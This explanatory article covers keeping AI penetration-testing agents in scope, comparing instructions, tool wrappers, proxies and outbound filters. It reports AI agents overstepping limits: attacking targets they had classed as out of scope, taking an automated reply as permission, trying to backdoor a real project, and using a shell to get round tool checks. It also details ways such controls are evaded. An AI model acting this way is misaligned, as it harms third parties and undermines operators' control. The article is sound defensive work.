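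The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model that assigns work to other models. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and ranked second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues report that no agent went out of scope.

A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The result therefore reflects both instructions and supervision. The agents also had less reason to break the rules than those in ScopeBench, because the network had 8,000 machines, which left plenty of other permitted targets when one proved too difficult.

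Only five agent set-ups produced any findings, and others refused the task or stalled early. If all five had the same chance of a violation, and the runs were independent, five clean runs would be consistent with a true violation rate as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The agents also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A system may have to pass on a scope statement many times. ARTEMIS, for example, writes new instructions for each subordinate model, and on long jobs it summarises its progress, clears the context and starts again. A rule could be lost or changed at each of these handovers.

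Newer models can work alone for longer and get further into a network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. This capability test gave the models an objective and no other instructions, so it did not measure whether they would respect a scope.

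But it did show how easily an agent can take an unplanned route. AISI intended the models to take over the outer machines first, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services directly. Nobody had forbidden this, so the models broke no rule. AISI had also switched off internet access for these runs, so the models could not have attacked an outside project, whatever their instructions allowed.

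### Four ways an instruction fails

A scope statement can fail because the rule is incomplete or ambiguous, because the agent has the facts wrong, or because the agent understands the rule and breaks it. Operators need to distinguish these failures because better wording fixes only some of them.

An incomplete rule leaves out a case that its writer would have forbidden. In a real test that AISI ran in July 2026, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several exclusions. It did not, according to OpenAI, explain how the agents could use the open internet, and one of OpenAI's models took two unauthorised actions. The operator can fix much of this by adding a sentence that excludes everything not listed and another stating the purpose of the internet connection. The Iowa courthouse contract had a similar gap.

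An agent can also apply a clear and complete rule to the wrong facts. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes an agent that mistook two outside developers for people connected with its test, partly because a software project's name matched a keyword. Jayson Street made a similar mistake when he walked into the wrong bank in Beirut. A better-written rule would not have prevented either mistake. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to establish who owns a system before attacking it, and by having a person or program confirm the answer. The confirmation matters because an agent that has already misidentified the owner may accept weak evidence that it is right.

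Ambiguity about scope is hard to remove. When five experts independently labelled 100 runs from ScopeBench tasks, they all agreed on whether the agent had violated the scope in only 68 of them. The judge's mistakes were mostly in the disputed runs. Since specialists can disagree about whether a completed action broke a rule, an agent will sometimes misjudge an action it is about to take.

A human tester who is unsure can call the client, and Astra often tried something similar. In the ten scenarios where it attacked most often, it asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. The only reply Astra received was an automated message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." It treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

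This message, the default in a widely used testing program, is meant to keep an unattended agent working, but it is a poor answer to a question about scope. An operator could easily replace it with a statement that nobody is available and the scope has not changed. This would remove the ambiguity, though an agent may still find another justification for going out of scope.

Finally, an agent may break a rule it understands. Astra sometimes attacked a target after classing it as out of scope in its own reasoning. The reasons it gave were that the attack was harmless, that nothing explicitly forbade it, or that no other route remained. These may not be the real cause of its behaviour, because a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate account of how it reached a decision. Either way, the operator needs a more reliable model or a control that does not depend on the model's choice,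 because a clearer explanation won't help when the agent has already identified the boundary correctly.

ScopeBench had no attacker trying to mislead the agents, so planted text does not explain these results. In OpenAI's tests of whether a user could override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of attempts. A model can therefore be very good at ignoring other people's attempts to change its instructions and still abandon them to finish its task.

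### Rules that are hard to enforce without words

Despite these failures, operators still need instructions, because some rules, such as "Do not change a ticket's owner", are very difficult to express in any other way. An outbound filter can't enforce that rule, because a list of permitted machines can't capture it. Narrower credentials don't help either, because the agent already has an ordinary user's account, and the test is meant to find out what such an account can do.

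The website's owner could remove the function that lets ordinary users reassign tickets, but that function is a security flaw, so removing it would fix the problem before the tester could report it. A tool wrapper could refuse the request, but someone would have to know about the function and write a rule for it in advance, and clients hire penetration testers partly to find functions that nobody remembers.

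The clinic might also let the agent show that it can read appointments on the application server but ask it to open only one patient's entry. It might tell the agent to report a nurse's password without using it, or to stop once it has demonstrated control of the server. Whether a command breaks these rules depends on how much data the agent reads, whose password it is using and what it has already proved, so a command that was acceptable the first time can be a violation when repeated.

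Enforcing such a rule from outside therefore requires something that can interpret a call in context. Caldwell and colleagues considered a simple program that searches the record of each run for the hidden flag. It would have found only 46 of the 331 violations that the judge reported after the flag check. To find the rest, a program would need a list of every forbidden machine, account and operation for each task, including all their alternative names. Compiling these lists would be a lot of work even for 30 small websites whose designers knew all the boundaries.

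## Checking each tool call against the scope

The rules of engagement usually list the machines in scope, and that list is much shorter than a list of every forbidden operation would be. A tool wrapper, the code between the agent and a tool, can check each call against the list of machines before the tool runs and refuse any call aimed at a machine that isn't on it.

This works only if the wrapper reads the target of each call correctly and the agent has no other way to act.

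### One call, step by step

Suppose the clinic and the tester have agreed this allowlist, with fictional names and addresses:

| System | Name | Address | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, booking website | book.clinic.example | 192.0.2.10 | Any test |
| B, application server | app.clinic.example | 192.0.2.20 | Any test |
| S, sign-on service | login.clinic.example | 192.0.2.30 | Log in with the test account |

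A separate exclusion list contains the records database D, at 192.0.2.40, and the partner laboratory's server L, at 198.51.100.7. The allowlist alone would refuse both, but the exclusions protect against a later mistake in the allowlist. If someone widens it to every address that starts with 192.0.2, the wrapper will still refuse D.

The wrapper runs this procedure for every call:

```
check(call):
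    write the call to the log
    if the tool has no wrapper:                    REFUSE
    target  = the machine named in the arguments
    if there is no target, or more than one:       REFUSE
    address = look up target
    if target or address is on the exclusion list: REFUSE
    rule    = allowlist entry for target and address
    if there is no such entry:                     REFUSE
    if the rule does not permit this action:       ASK A PERSON
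    RUN the tool against address
```

Here is what happens to three calls from the clinic engagement:

| Step | Scan W for open ports | Connect to the database on D | Log in to S as a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the arguments | book.clinic.example | 192.0.2.40 | login.clinic.example |
| Address after lookup | 192.0.2.10 | 192.0.2.40 | 192.0.2.30 |
| Exclusion list | No match | Match | No match |
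| Allowlist | Entry for W | | Entry for S |
| Action | Permitted | | Not permitted with this account |
| Result | Run | Refuse | Ask a person |

The wrapper stops the nurse's login because the entry for S specifies an account as well as a machine. Whoever receives the question can then phone the clinic.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure in *Agentic Security*, based on their experience building a testing platform. Each call includes its target in a separate field as well as in the arguments. The program checks that field first, then rejects the call if the arguments contain a second target. It runs the tool with a time limit and returns the output marked as data to guard against prompt injection.

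### When a correct check gives the wrong result

The wrapper can apply the lists perfectly and still let a tool contact the wrong machine, usually because the tool reaches a different target from the one the wrapper checked.

A redirect is a web server's reply that sends the visitor's software to another page, possibly on another machine. Many tools follow redirects automatically within a single call. If the clinic's booking website redirects patients' requests for test results to the laboratory, a call that the wrapper approved for W can end up at L. The operator can prevent this by turning off automatic redirects, so the tool returns the new address to the agent. To continue, the agent has to make another call, which the wrapper also checks.

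The address behind a name can also change between the wrapper's lookup and the tool's own. The owner may be moving a website, or someone who controls the name may switch the address deliberately, a technique called DNS rebinding. The procedure above prevents this by looking up the name once and giving the tool the address it has checked. It also compares the address with the allowlist. If the scope lists only names, the check depends entirely on the lookup being correct. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' authorisation rules, acknowledges the general problem that a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the program that enforces the rules follows them correctly.

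Checking only addresses causes a different problem, because hosting companies often put many customers' websites on one address. The server uses the name in each request to choose between them. If W shared its address with a neighbouring shop's website, an allowlist of addresses would permit attacks on both, so the wrapper has to check the name in the request too. Even then, a flaw in the shared server could expose every site on it, which is one reason PTES advises getting the hosting provider's permission.

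Clients often describe their scope with a wildcard such as `*.clinic.example`, which covers every name ending in `.clinic.example`. One of those names, perhaps `careers.clinic.example`, may point to a recruitment company's server. The name matches the wildcard, but the clinic can't authorise an attack on that company's server.

Wildcards with exceptions are harder still. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a scope that covers all subdomains of a company except `staging.example.com`. If the agent discovers `internal-staging.example.com`, a literal reading of the exception permits it, though the client may well have meant to exclude it. The paper proposes a model that scores how likely each new name is to be in scope and sends doubtful ones, such as a name that scores 0.55, to a person. This model always gives the same answer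 to the same question, whereas a language model may interpret the same wildcard differently on different calls. Its consistency makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

Sometimes the arguments don't contain the target. Many scanning tools accept a file that lists the machines to scan, so the wrapper receives only the file's name. The wrapper would have to open the file, check every line and give the tool a private copy, so that nothing could change the list after the check. Forbidding such files and requiring one target per call is simpler.

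dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, lists twelve cases that a scope check should refuse and log, including redirects, changed addresses and wildcards that are too broad. He has so far run a smaller set of tests on his own open-source testing program, NeuroSploit. The program uses a signed grant that states the scope, which the agent can narrow during a run but cannot widen. In five of the six tests, the program behaved as it should. It rejected grants that were altered, expired or signed with the wrong key, for example, and it removed an out-of-scope machine from the list of permitted targets.

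In the sixth test, the main target was outside the grant. The program surveyed it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed, because nothing compared the main target with the grant. All 312 of the program's automated tests had passed, including 27 on authorisation and scope. Those tests could show that the scope check gave the right answers when it ran, but not that it ran every time.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

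Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that a user who could write programs might take control of the whole system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

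Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamperproof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. He rejected a commercial operating system of the time by this standard, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to normal operation, recovery, shutdown, maintenance and start-up, which is where the gap in NeuroSploit was.

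Even a careful designer can overestimate how much a monitor covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) controls agents' tool calls from within the operating system. Its developer first claimed to have covered all 123 paths from the agent to the system, but withdrew the claim after he built a test that found 59 paths, of which his checks covered only 43. An operator who relies on a wrapper should ask for a list of such paths, because even if the wrapper checks every tool call, the agent may have other ways to reach the system.

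If an agent has only wrapped tools, checking each call can give a guarantee that an instruction can't. Noumi and colleagues define a function g(a), which equals 1 if the target of call a is in scope and 0 if it is not. The control program runs a call only if g(a) = 1, so an out-of-scope call has zero chance of running, whichever model proposes it. This holds even if planted text has taken complete control of the model, because the model can still only propose calls.

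The guarantee has two conditions. First, g must identify the machine the tool will actually contact, but a redirect can send the tool to a different one. Second, every action the agent can take must pass through g, and general shell access breaks this condition.

An agent with general shell access can run any command on the attack machine, including programs it writes itself. Suppose the clinic's operator wraps a port scanner and a web client but also gives the agent a shell. The wrapper will block a scan of D, but the agent can write a few lines of code that connect to D without using either tool. Anderson described the equivalent problem for 1970s computers. He thought a secure system for looking up records was possible if users had only the system's own facilities and could not use them for general programming.

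In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) and found this weakness. The products placed their access checks in individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell. They also found that a task could be reported as stopped while its process was still running. A wrapper that enforces a time limit must therefore end every process its tool has started.

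A shell can also undermine the requirement that the monitor be tamperproof. If the wrapper and its allowlist are on the attack machine and the agent's commands run with the same privileges as the wrapper, the agent may be able to edit the list. The operator should keep both on another machine, or at least under an account that the agent can't use.

An agent with a shell can bypass a wrapper, but the wrapper can still prevent mistakes. If the agent uses the wrapped tool, the wrapper will catch a mistyped address or a machine that the agent wrongly believes belongs to the client. It won't stop an agent that understands the boundary and decides to cross it, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of AISI's simulations.

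### What the main designs cost

The most restrictive design gives the agent a small set of typed tools. A typed tool accepts only certain fields, such as a machine, a port and a type of scan, so the wrapper doesn't have to interpret free text. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a penetration testing agent with such adapters for Nmap, a network scanner, and Metasploit, a collection of programs that exploit known flaws. The Nmap adapter takes the first valid scanning command from the model's output and runs it with a time limit. It is meant to make the agent reliable, but the same structure would make a scope check easy to add.

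The drawback is that the agent can do only what someone has built a tool for. If it finds an unusual flaw in the clinic's booking website, it may need to write a new program to show that an intruder could exploit the flaw, but it has no tool to run that program. Most developers of testing agents have not accepted this restriction. According to the survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), most research systems let their agents run Python programs, and shell commands are the other standard general-purpose tool.

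Typed tools also become less restrictive once the agent has taken over a machine. APT-Agent tries to turn a basic connection to a captured machine into one that lets it control files, processes and the network. If it succeeds, it has close to general shell access on that machine, whatever limits apply on its own machine. In the clinic engagement, a wrapper would approve a command on B because B is in scope, even if the command opened D's database. The operator could allow only a few fixed commands on captured machines, such as one that reports which account the agent controls. That would prove the break-in, but the agent could not test how much further an intruder could go.

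Scanning shell commands reduces the agent's capability much less, because the agent keeps its shell. A scanner searches the text of each command for machine names and addresses before the command runs. Mantis' *Safety rails*, a documentation page for a system of bug-hunting agents, describes a scanner that logs a warning when it finds an out-of-scope machine but blocks the command only if the machine is on a separate deny list, which the operator fills in for each session.

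Allowing everything that nobody has explicitly forbidden reverses a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, which is to refuse everything that nobody has explicitly permitted. They justify the principle by comparing mistakes. If someone forgets to permit a machine, the agent is refused and the operator soon notices, but if someone forgets to forbid one, the agent can reach it and probably nobody notices.

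A scanner that blocks everything outside the allowlist would follow the principle but still depend on the text of the command. ROE Gate's vendor page, *Your AI Pentest Agent Has No Rules. Until Now*, claims that its product finds network targets in any command, even inside scripts. No scanner can do this reliably, because a program can work out its target while it is running. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe rules that block commands by their text as "guardrails against accidents".

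Strict scanners also get in the way of ordinary work. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recalls writing more than 80 patterns for commands that Claude Code could run without permission. The patterns failed because Claude Code often joined several commands into a single line that matched none of them.

A third design sends the agent's traffic through a scope-aware proxy, a program that forwards each web request only if the scope permits it. The proxy reads the request that the tool actually sends, so it can check redirects, names on shared servers and targets that came from a file. It checks requests from any program, so the agent can keep its shell. Escape's *AI Pentesting Scope* describes a commercial platform with such a proxy, whose strict mode still permits read-only requests to some shared hosting networks so that pages display properly.

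The proxy must be the only way out of the attack machine, so the operator also needs a network filter that blocks every other connection, whichever tool opens it. This restricts the agent mostly outside the web, because remote logins, database connections and file sharing use other protocols. The operator must either provide a separate proxy for each or do without them. To read encrypted requests, the proxy must also decrypt and re-encrypt them, and some tools refuse to work with a proxy that does this.

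The check can also sit underneath all the tools. A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file or a network connection. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor for software engineering agents that intercepts these requests. A prepared list settles the common ones, and a language model judges whether the rest are safe and necessary for the task. This covers programs that the agent writes itself, but the decisions about unfamiliar requests are only as good as the model. For a penetration test, the operator could replace the model with the agreed list of addresses.

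| Design | What it checks | Does it cover programs the agent writes? | Main cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | The target field of each call | The agent can't run any on the attack machine | No custom programs |
| Scanner of shell commands | The text of each command | Not reliably | Little if it only warns; many false refusals if it is strict |
| Scope-aware proxy | Each web request | Yes, for web traffic, if a filter closes the other ways out | Tools that use other protocols |
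| System-call monitor | Each request to the operating system | Yes, on the machine it monitors | Legitimate requests that the monitor wrongly refuses |

### Asking a person

The operator can also have a person approve calls before they run. An approval prompt pauses the agent and shows the proposed call. A person can interpret rules that are hard to program, such as a limit on how many patient records the agent may read, and can ask the client when a rule is unclear.

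*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who face too many approval prompts soon approve requests by default without understanding them, as computer users have long done with security warnings. Its data suggest that this happens because there are many calls to check and few violations. The 100 ScopeBench runs that five experts labelled averaged 49 tool calls each, and the experts judged 7.7 per cent of the calls to be out of scope. Someone reviewing every call in a typical run would therefore see about 45 acceptable calls and four violations. An ordinary engagement gives an agent less temptation to leave scope, so violations would probably be rarer and even easier to miss.

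If each agent makes one call every 20 seconds, the rate assumed earlier, a person supervising ten agents would face a new prompt every two seconds. Even reviewers with plenty of time would sometimes disagree, as the five experts did.

Products reduce the number of prompts by remembering answers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a prompt that offers "Yes", "No" and an option not to ask again about commands of the same form. If the user chooses the third option, Claude Code saves that permission for future sessions in the same project. A permission that a penetration tester gives during one client's test could therefore still apply during the next client's. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that designers should be sceptical of systems that remember the result of a check, because the authority behind it may change. An operator can reduce this risk by deleting all saved permissions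 at the end of each engagement.

An approval can also be too broad within a single engagement. Approval to log in to S with one account should not let the agent log in with another. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so that changing any argument cancels the approval. This is precise, but it brings back the original problem, because an agent that tries ten slightly different requests will produce ten prompts.

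The wrapper can decide all the clear cases itself. A person then needs to review only the use of new machines and new credentials, as suggested earlier, and any actions the allowlist doesn't permit. Each approval can cover one account on one machine for a limited time. The approval prompt should show what the wrapper has established, such as the address, its owner if known and the rule that applies, because the agent's description may repeat the mistake the reviewer needs to catch. Repeated refusals should also stop the run, as they do in ROE Gate's product after three in a row.

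A second language model can do some of the reviewing without getting tired. Caldwell and colleagues found that it must be given the client's scope to recognise violations, and that it makes errors even then.

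## Filtering outbound connections from the attack machine

An outbound filter works on the attack machine's network traffic, so it doesn't have to interpret the agent's commands. The same rules apply to a wrapped scanner and to a program the agent has just written. An agent with general shell access can bypass a wrapper but not a filter on its only route to the network.

In the clinic engagement, the filter would permit only W, B and S.

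### Building the list

The operator starts with an empty allowlist, which refuses every connection, and adds destinations one at a time. Each entry should name a port as well as a machine. The agent only has to log in to S, so the entry for S can allow only the port for encrypted web traffic. The entries for W and B probably need to allow every port, because the test includes looking for forgotten services on those targets.

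Operators should check what a product means by *allowlist*. In Docker's *Network policies*, the documentation for a tool that isolates coding agents, "allowlist mode" permits all traffic except to blocked destinations, while "denylist mode" blocks everything by default. An operator who chose by name would get the opposite of what they wanted.

It is hard to list every necessary destination in advance. *Network architecture*, part of the documentation for Amazon Web Services' sample platform for coding agents, recommends that the filter only log traffic at first. The operator studies one or two weeks of logs, adds the missing domains to the allowlist and then starts blocking. This is sensible for an agent that writes code, but an intrusion agent would spend those weeks attacking systems with no connections blocked. It is safer to block from the start and check the refused connections for missing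 destinations.

Each engagement also needs its own list. In the AWS sample, all sessions share one set of rules, so a domain allowed for one project is allowed for all of them. A testing firm that copied this design would let the clinic's agent connect to the firm's other clients.

### Where the filter has to run

The agent must not be able to change the filter or switch it off. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, 2026) describes taking three attempts to reach a design that meets this condition.

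The first attempt used settings in the agent's environment that tell programs to send their traffic through a proxy. Most software follows these settings, but a program can ignore them. The second attempt put the agent on an internal network with no route to the outside, and connected only the proxy to both sides. This was better, but the agent could still use Docker's name lookup service and might reach other services on the host, the computer running its isolated environment. The third attempt added firewall rules on the host that accept traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The proxy settings remain to help ordinary software find the proxy, but security no longer depends on them.

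Filters inside the attack machine are especially weak for penetration testing, because many of the tools need administrator rights, and an agent with those rights can rewrite the machine's firewall rules. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents on its code-hosting platform. The design removes the agent's right to change network settings and repeats the restrictions on the host. An intrusion agent may need that right, for example to set up a network tunnel, so its filter should run on the host or on a separate gateway, under an account whose credentials the agent can't obtain.

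The filter should also cover the whole machine. Another GitHub firewall, for its Copilot coding agent, covers only the processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, so it does not cover separate tool servers or programs from the set-up stage. A filter on the machine's network connection covers those too.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the filter breaks. If the proxy in GitHub's design crashes, the agent loses its connection. The AWS sample instead lets name lookups through when the filter on them is down, so that sessions of up to eight hours can continue. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without isolation if the isolation cannot start, unless a setting makes it stop. Continuing without these controls may suit a programmer, but an intrusion agent should stop when its filter fails.

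### Filtering by address, by name or by request

The simplest filter checks the destination address and port of each connection. It works for every protocol, including remote logins and database connections. However, it can't distinguish between two websites that share an address, and its address list goes out of date when a hosted service moves to a new one.

A name filter handles changing addresses better. For encrypted web traffic, it reads the domain name that the agent's program states when it opens the connection. However, the program can state a false name. AWS's network firewall doesn't look up the name to check it and ignores the address when it applies its domain lists, so AWS suggests adding separate address rules. Anthropic and Docker also warn about domain fronting, in which a program uses a permitted name to reach a different site behind the same service. A newer web encryption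 option, Encrypted Client Hello, can hide the name completely, according to Blaxel's vendor guide *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox*. The filter should therefore refuse connections whose name it can't read.

Because an inspecting proxy decrypts each request, it can permit one page on a website and refuse another, or permit downloads and refuse uploads. The proxy that simedw describes also looks up names itself, refuses those that lead to private addresses and connects only to the address it checked. Docker's proxy skips the address check for hosts that the user has allowed, which makes it faster, but a wrong lookup for one of those names would go unnoticed. Operators who test inside a client's network have to list the permitted private addresses rather than refuse them all, because the targets usually have private addresses.

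| Filter | What it reads | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By address | Address, port and protocol | Which website on a shared address; what the request does | Addresses go out of date |
| By name | The domain name that the program states | False or hidden names; what the request does | Mostly limited to web traffic |
| Inspecting proxy | The whole web request | Anything outside the web protocols it handles | Breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate |

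GitHub filters by name unless the user turns on decryption. For a penetration test, combining address rules with an inspecting proxy probably works best. The address rules can cover the targets, where the agent needs many protocols, and the proxy can cover other services, where it needs only a few kinds of web request.

### Routes that are easy to miss

A list that covers only ordinary connections over IPv4, the older and more familiar kind of internet address, is incomplete.

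**Name lookups.** To find an address, a machine sends the domain name to a lookup server, which may forward it to a server run by the domain's owner. The lookup can therefore carry data out, even if the filter blocks every later connection. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* notes that lookups through AWS's standard service bypass AWS's network firewall and need a separate filter. GitHub permits lookups only through servers the operator trusts. This blocks direct contact with a hostile server, but a trusted server can still forward a lookup to one. The design simedw describes removes lookups from the agent's environment and leaves them to the proxy. In the clinic engagement, the operator could store the three permitted names and addresses in a file on A, so that A needs no lookup server.

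The AWS sample filters domain names only at the DNS lookup, so it can't stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address. AWS accepts this gap for a confused agent but not for a sophisticated adversary. An intrusion agent has an adversary's skills even when it is only confused, so it needs the stricter design.

Many machines have an address in the newer IPv6 format as well as an IPv4 address. Firewall rules written for IPv4 don't apply to IPv6 traffic, so the operator has to write a second set for IPv6 or turn IPv6 off.

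**Cloud metadata.** A machine rented from a cloud provider can usually get information about itself from a metadata service at a local address. On AWS, the reply can include temporary credentials for the operator's own cloud account. An agent could use them to enter the operator's systems, which no client could put in scope. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* lists both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address for the service and explains how to disable it. If both addresses are enabled, blocking only the IPv4 one leaves the service reachable. Filtering on the attack machine also doesn't block access to the metadata service of a captured machine, so an agent that took over a cloud server in scope might collect that server's credentials.

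**Incoming connections.** Testers often make a captured machine connect back to the attack machine. If a filter checks only the connections that A opens, A can still reply to machines that connect to it. For example, if the agent left a file in shared storage and someone at the partner laboratory opened it, L could connect to A even though A can't connect to L. The operator should therefore accept incoming connections only from W and B.

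### How far the agent can still get

If the operator closes all these routes, A can contact only the permitted destinations. But the agent's job is to take over some of them, and it can then use the captured machines' network connections.

Let P be the set of permitted destinations. Say that system x connects to system y if x can open a connection to y that the agent could use. The reachable set R contains every system the agent might get to, and two rules define it:

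1. Every system in P is in R.
2. If x is in R, the agent can take over x, and x connects to y, then y is in R.

To find R, start with P and apply the second rule until it adds nothing new. The filter determines P but doesn't affect the second rule, because traffic from x to y never passes through the filter.

If the agent can take over a system in P that has a usable connection to a system outside P, the second rule adds the outside system, and R is larger than P. Otherwise, R equals P. An outbound filter therefore confines the agent to the permitted destinations only if there is no such connection.

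"Take over" has to include systems the agent can use as a go-between without fully controlling them, such as a website that fetches any page a visitor names.

In the clinic engagement, P contains W, B and S. W connects to B, which is already in R. B connects to D, and D connects to L, so D and L join R too. The filter has cut A's direct contacts from five systems to three, but all five are still in R.

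| Situation | Systems A can contact directly | Reachable set R |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | W, B, S, D, L |
| Filter permits W, B and S | 3 | W, B, S, D, L |
| Filter permits only W and S | 2 | W, B, S, D, L |
| Filter permits W, B and S, and the agent can't take over D | 3 | W, B, S, D |
| Filter permits W, B and S, and the clinic cuts the connection from B to D | 3 | W, B, S |
| No filter, and the clinic cuts the connection from B to D | 5 | W, B, S, D, L |

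Removing B from the allowlist leaves R unchanged, because the agent can still reach B through W. Blocking the connection from B to D brings R back to three systems, but only if the outbound filter is also in place, since otherwise A could contact D directly. The clinic has to block the B-to-D connection with a filter between its own systems.

R is a worst case. The agent may fail to take over B, or find that B's account on D lets it do very little. But the operator can't rely on the agent failing, since the clinic is paying to find out whether someone can take over B. The operator also usually can't calculate R before the test, because the client may not know about every connection. A reasonable approach is to assume that the agent can take over every in-scope system and ask the client what each one connects to. If the client can't answer for one of them, the operator should treat R as unknown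 and not promise that the filter will keep the agent in scope.

The result also shows that a filter can contain the agent when the conditions hold. If the clinic put copies of W, B and S on a separate network with no connections to anything else, the agent could take over all three and still be unable to reach any other machine. This would be true of any agent, however capable, that couldn't break the filter or the separation itself.

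### Permitted but not in scope

An allowlist usually includes destinations outside the scope. The agent has to log in to S but is not allowed to attack it. It may also need a package repository, a public store of software, to install tools. If its control program runs on the attack machine, that program must also be able to reach the model provider. The strictest preset in Docker's *Policies* blocks even the model provider until the user permits it.

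Some commercial testing products keep two lists. Shah, of the security company Aikido, explains in *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* that customers mark some domains as attackable and others as only accessible. Aikido's network controls block all other domains. Its agents can reach a login portal on the accessible list, and only their instructions forbid attacking it. AWS's testing product has a similar list for services such as the login providers Okta and Auth0 and the payment company Stripe. These companies have many other customers and have not agreed to the client's test. For systems that agents may access but not attack, the operator again relies on instructions, with the failure rates that ScopeBench and AISI measured.

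Each supporting service also belongs to P. Suppose the clinic's operator adds U, a server that downloads software updates from the internet and stores them for A. P grows by one system, but if the agent can take over U, the second rule also adds everything U can contact, which may be the entire internet. OpenAI met this problem in July 2026, when a package proxy was the only permitted way out of a test environment. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, according to the research company Forrester.

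The number of such services can grow quickly. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list of about 70 domains that users of its coding agent, Codex, can choose for software downloads. The list includes `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `github.com`, and anyone can publish on GitHub. Such a list may be convenient for programming, but it is far too broad for an intrusion agent.

The operator can avoid most of these entries. Codex has full internet access while set-up scripts install the software, and by default loses it before the agent starts work. An operator can likewise install the testing tools first and then remove internet access. Running the control program on a separate machine takes the model provider off the attack machine's list. If the agent needs more packages during the test, the operator can copy a fixed collection to a server with no internet connection. Without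 internet access, the agent can't fetch a new tool or look up a recently discovered flaw, and a person may have to add what it needs.

For services that must remain reachable, the operator can permit reading only. Codex can restrict web requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for fetching information, and block methods that normally send or change data. Applying this limit to encrypted traffic requires a proxy that decrypts and inspects it, because the request method is encrypted too.

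| What the agent might do to a supporting service | Read-only access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Download software or documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Send data out inside the address of a request | Yes | Yes |
| Log in | Usually not | Yes |
| Create an account or publish a package | Usually not | Yes |
| Exploit a flaw in the service | Only a flaw that a reading request can trigger | Yes |

Read-only access would probably have stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, which depended on creating accounts and sending code to outside projects. It is much less useful against leaks, because an agent can put a short secret in the URL of a page it requests. A badly designed website may also change data in response to a GET request, which read-only access allows.

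Access to S can't be read-only, because logging in means sending a password. The proxy could instead allow login requests that use the test account's name and refuse all other requests that send data. The agent then couldn't use the nurse's password from the earlier example on this route.

### Checking the filter before a run

Operators should test a filter even if its settings look correct or the product is labelled a sandbox. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's open-source software for isolating programs. If the user listed no permitted domains, which should have been the strictest setting, the software did not properly enforce the network restrictions. Anthropic fixed this in a later version. The blog haitmg.pl reports that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed a similar problem in April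 2026 with AWS's service for running agents' code. Code running in the service's "sandbox" mode could still look up outside domain names and reach Amazon's file storage.

The test should run on the attack machine, with the rights that the agent will have and the exact settings planned for the engagement. The operator should use a machine of its own on the internet as the forbidden destination. Trying to connect to L would itself be an out-of-scope contact if the filter failed. The checks should include:

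- a connection to each permitted destination, which should succeed
- connections to the operator's outside machine by name, by IPv4 address and by IPv6 address, all of which should fail
- the same connections from a program that ignores the proxy settings, and over protocols other than the web
- a lookup of a name that is not on the list
- requests to both metadata addresses and to other services on the host
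- a connection from the outside machine to A.

The first check matters because, if the network is down, all the forbidden connections will fail too. Anthropic's *Development containers* describes a ready-made environment for Claude Code that checks its firewall rules each time it starts. However, the firewall permits outbound remote logins, which an intrusion agent could use to enter other machines, so an operator would need to block them and test that block separately.

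It is also worth stopping the filter deliberately to see whether the agent's connections stop with it.

Even if A passes every check, this shows only that A's direct contacts match P. To find out whether R is larger, someone has to repeat the checks from W, B and S, and the clinic's staff are best placed to do so.

### Checking it during a run

After the first test, someone may widen the list to solve a problem, or a permitted name may start to point to a different machine. The operator should repeat the checks at intervals and stop the run if one fails. At the rate of one call every 20 seconds assumed earlier, an hourly check would allow up to 180 calls between a fault and its discovery, so a shorter interval is better.

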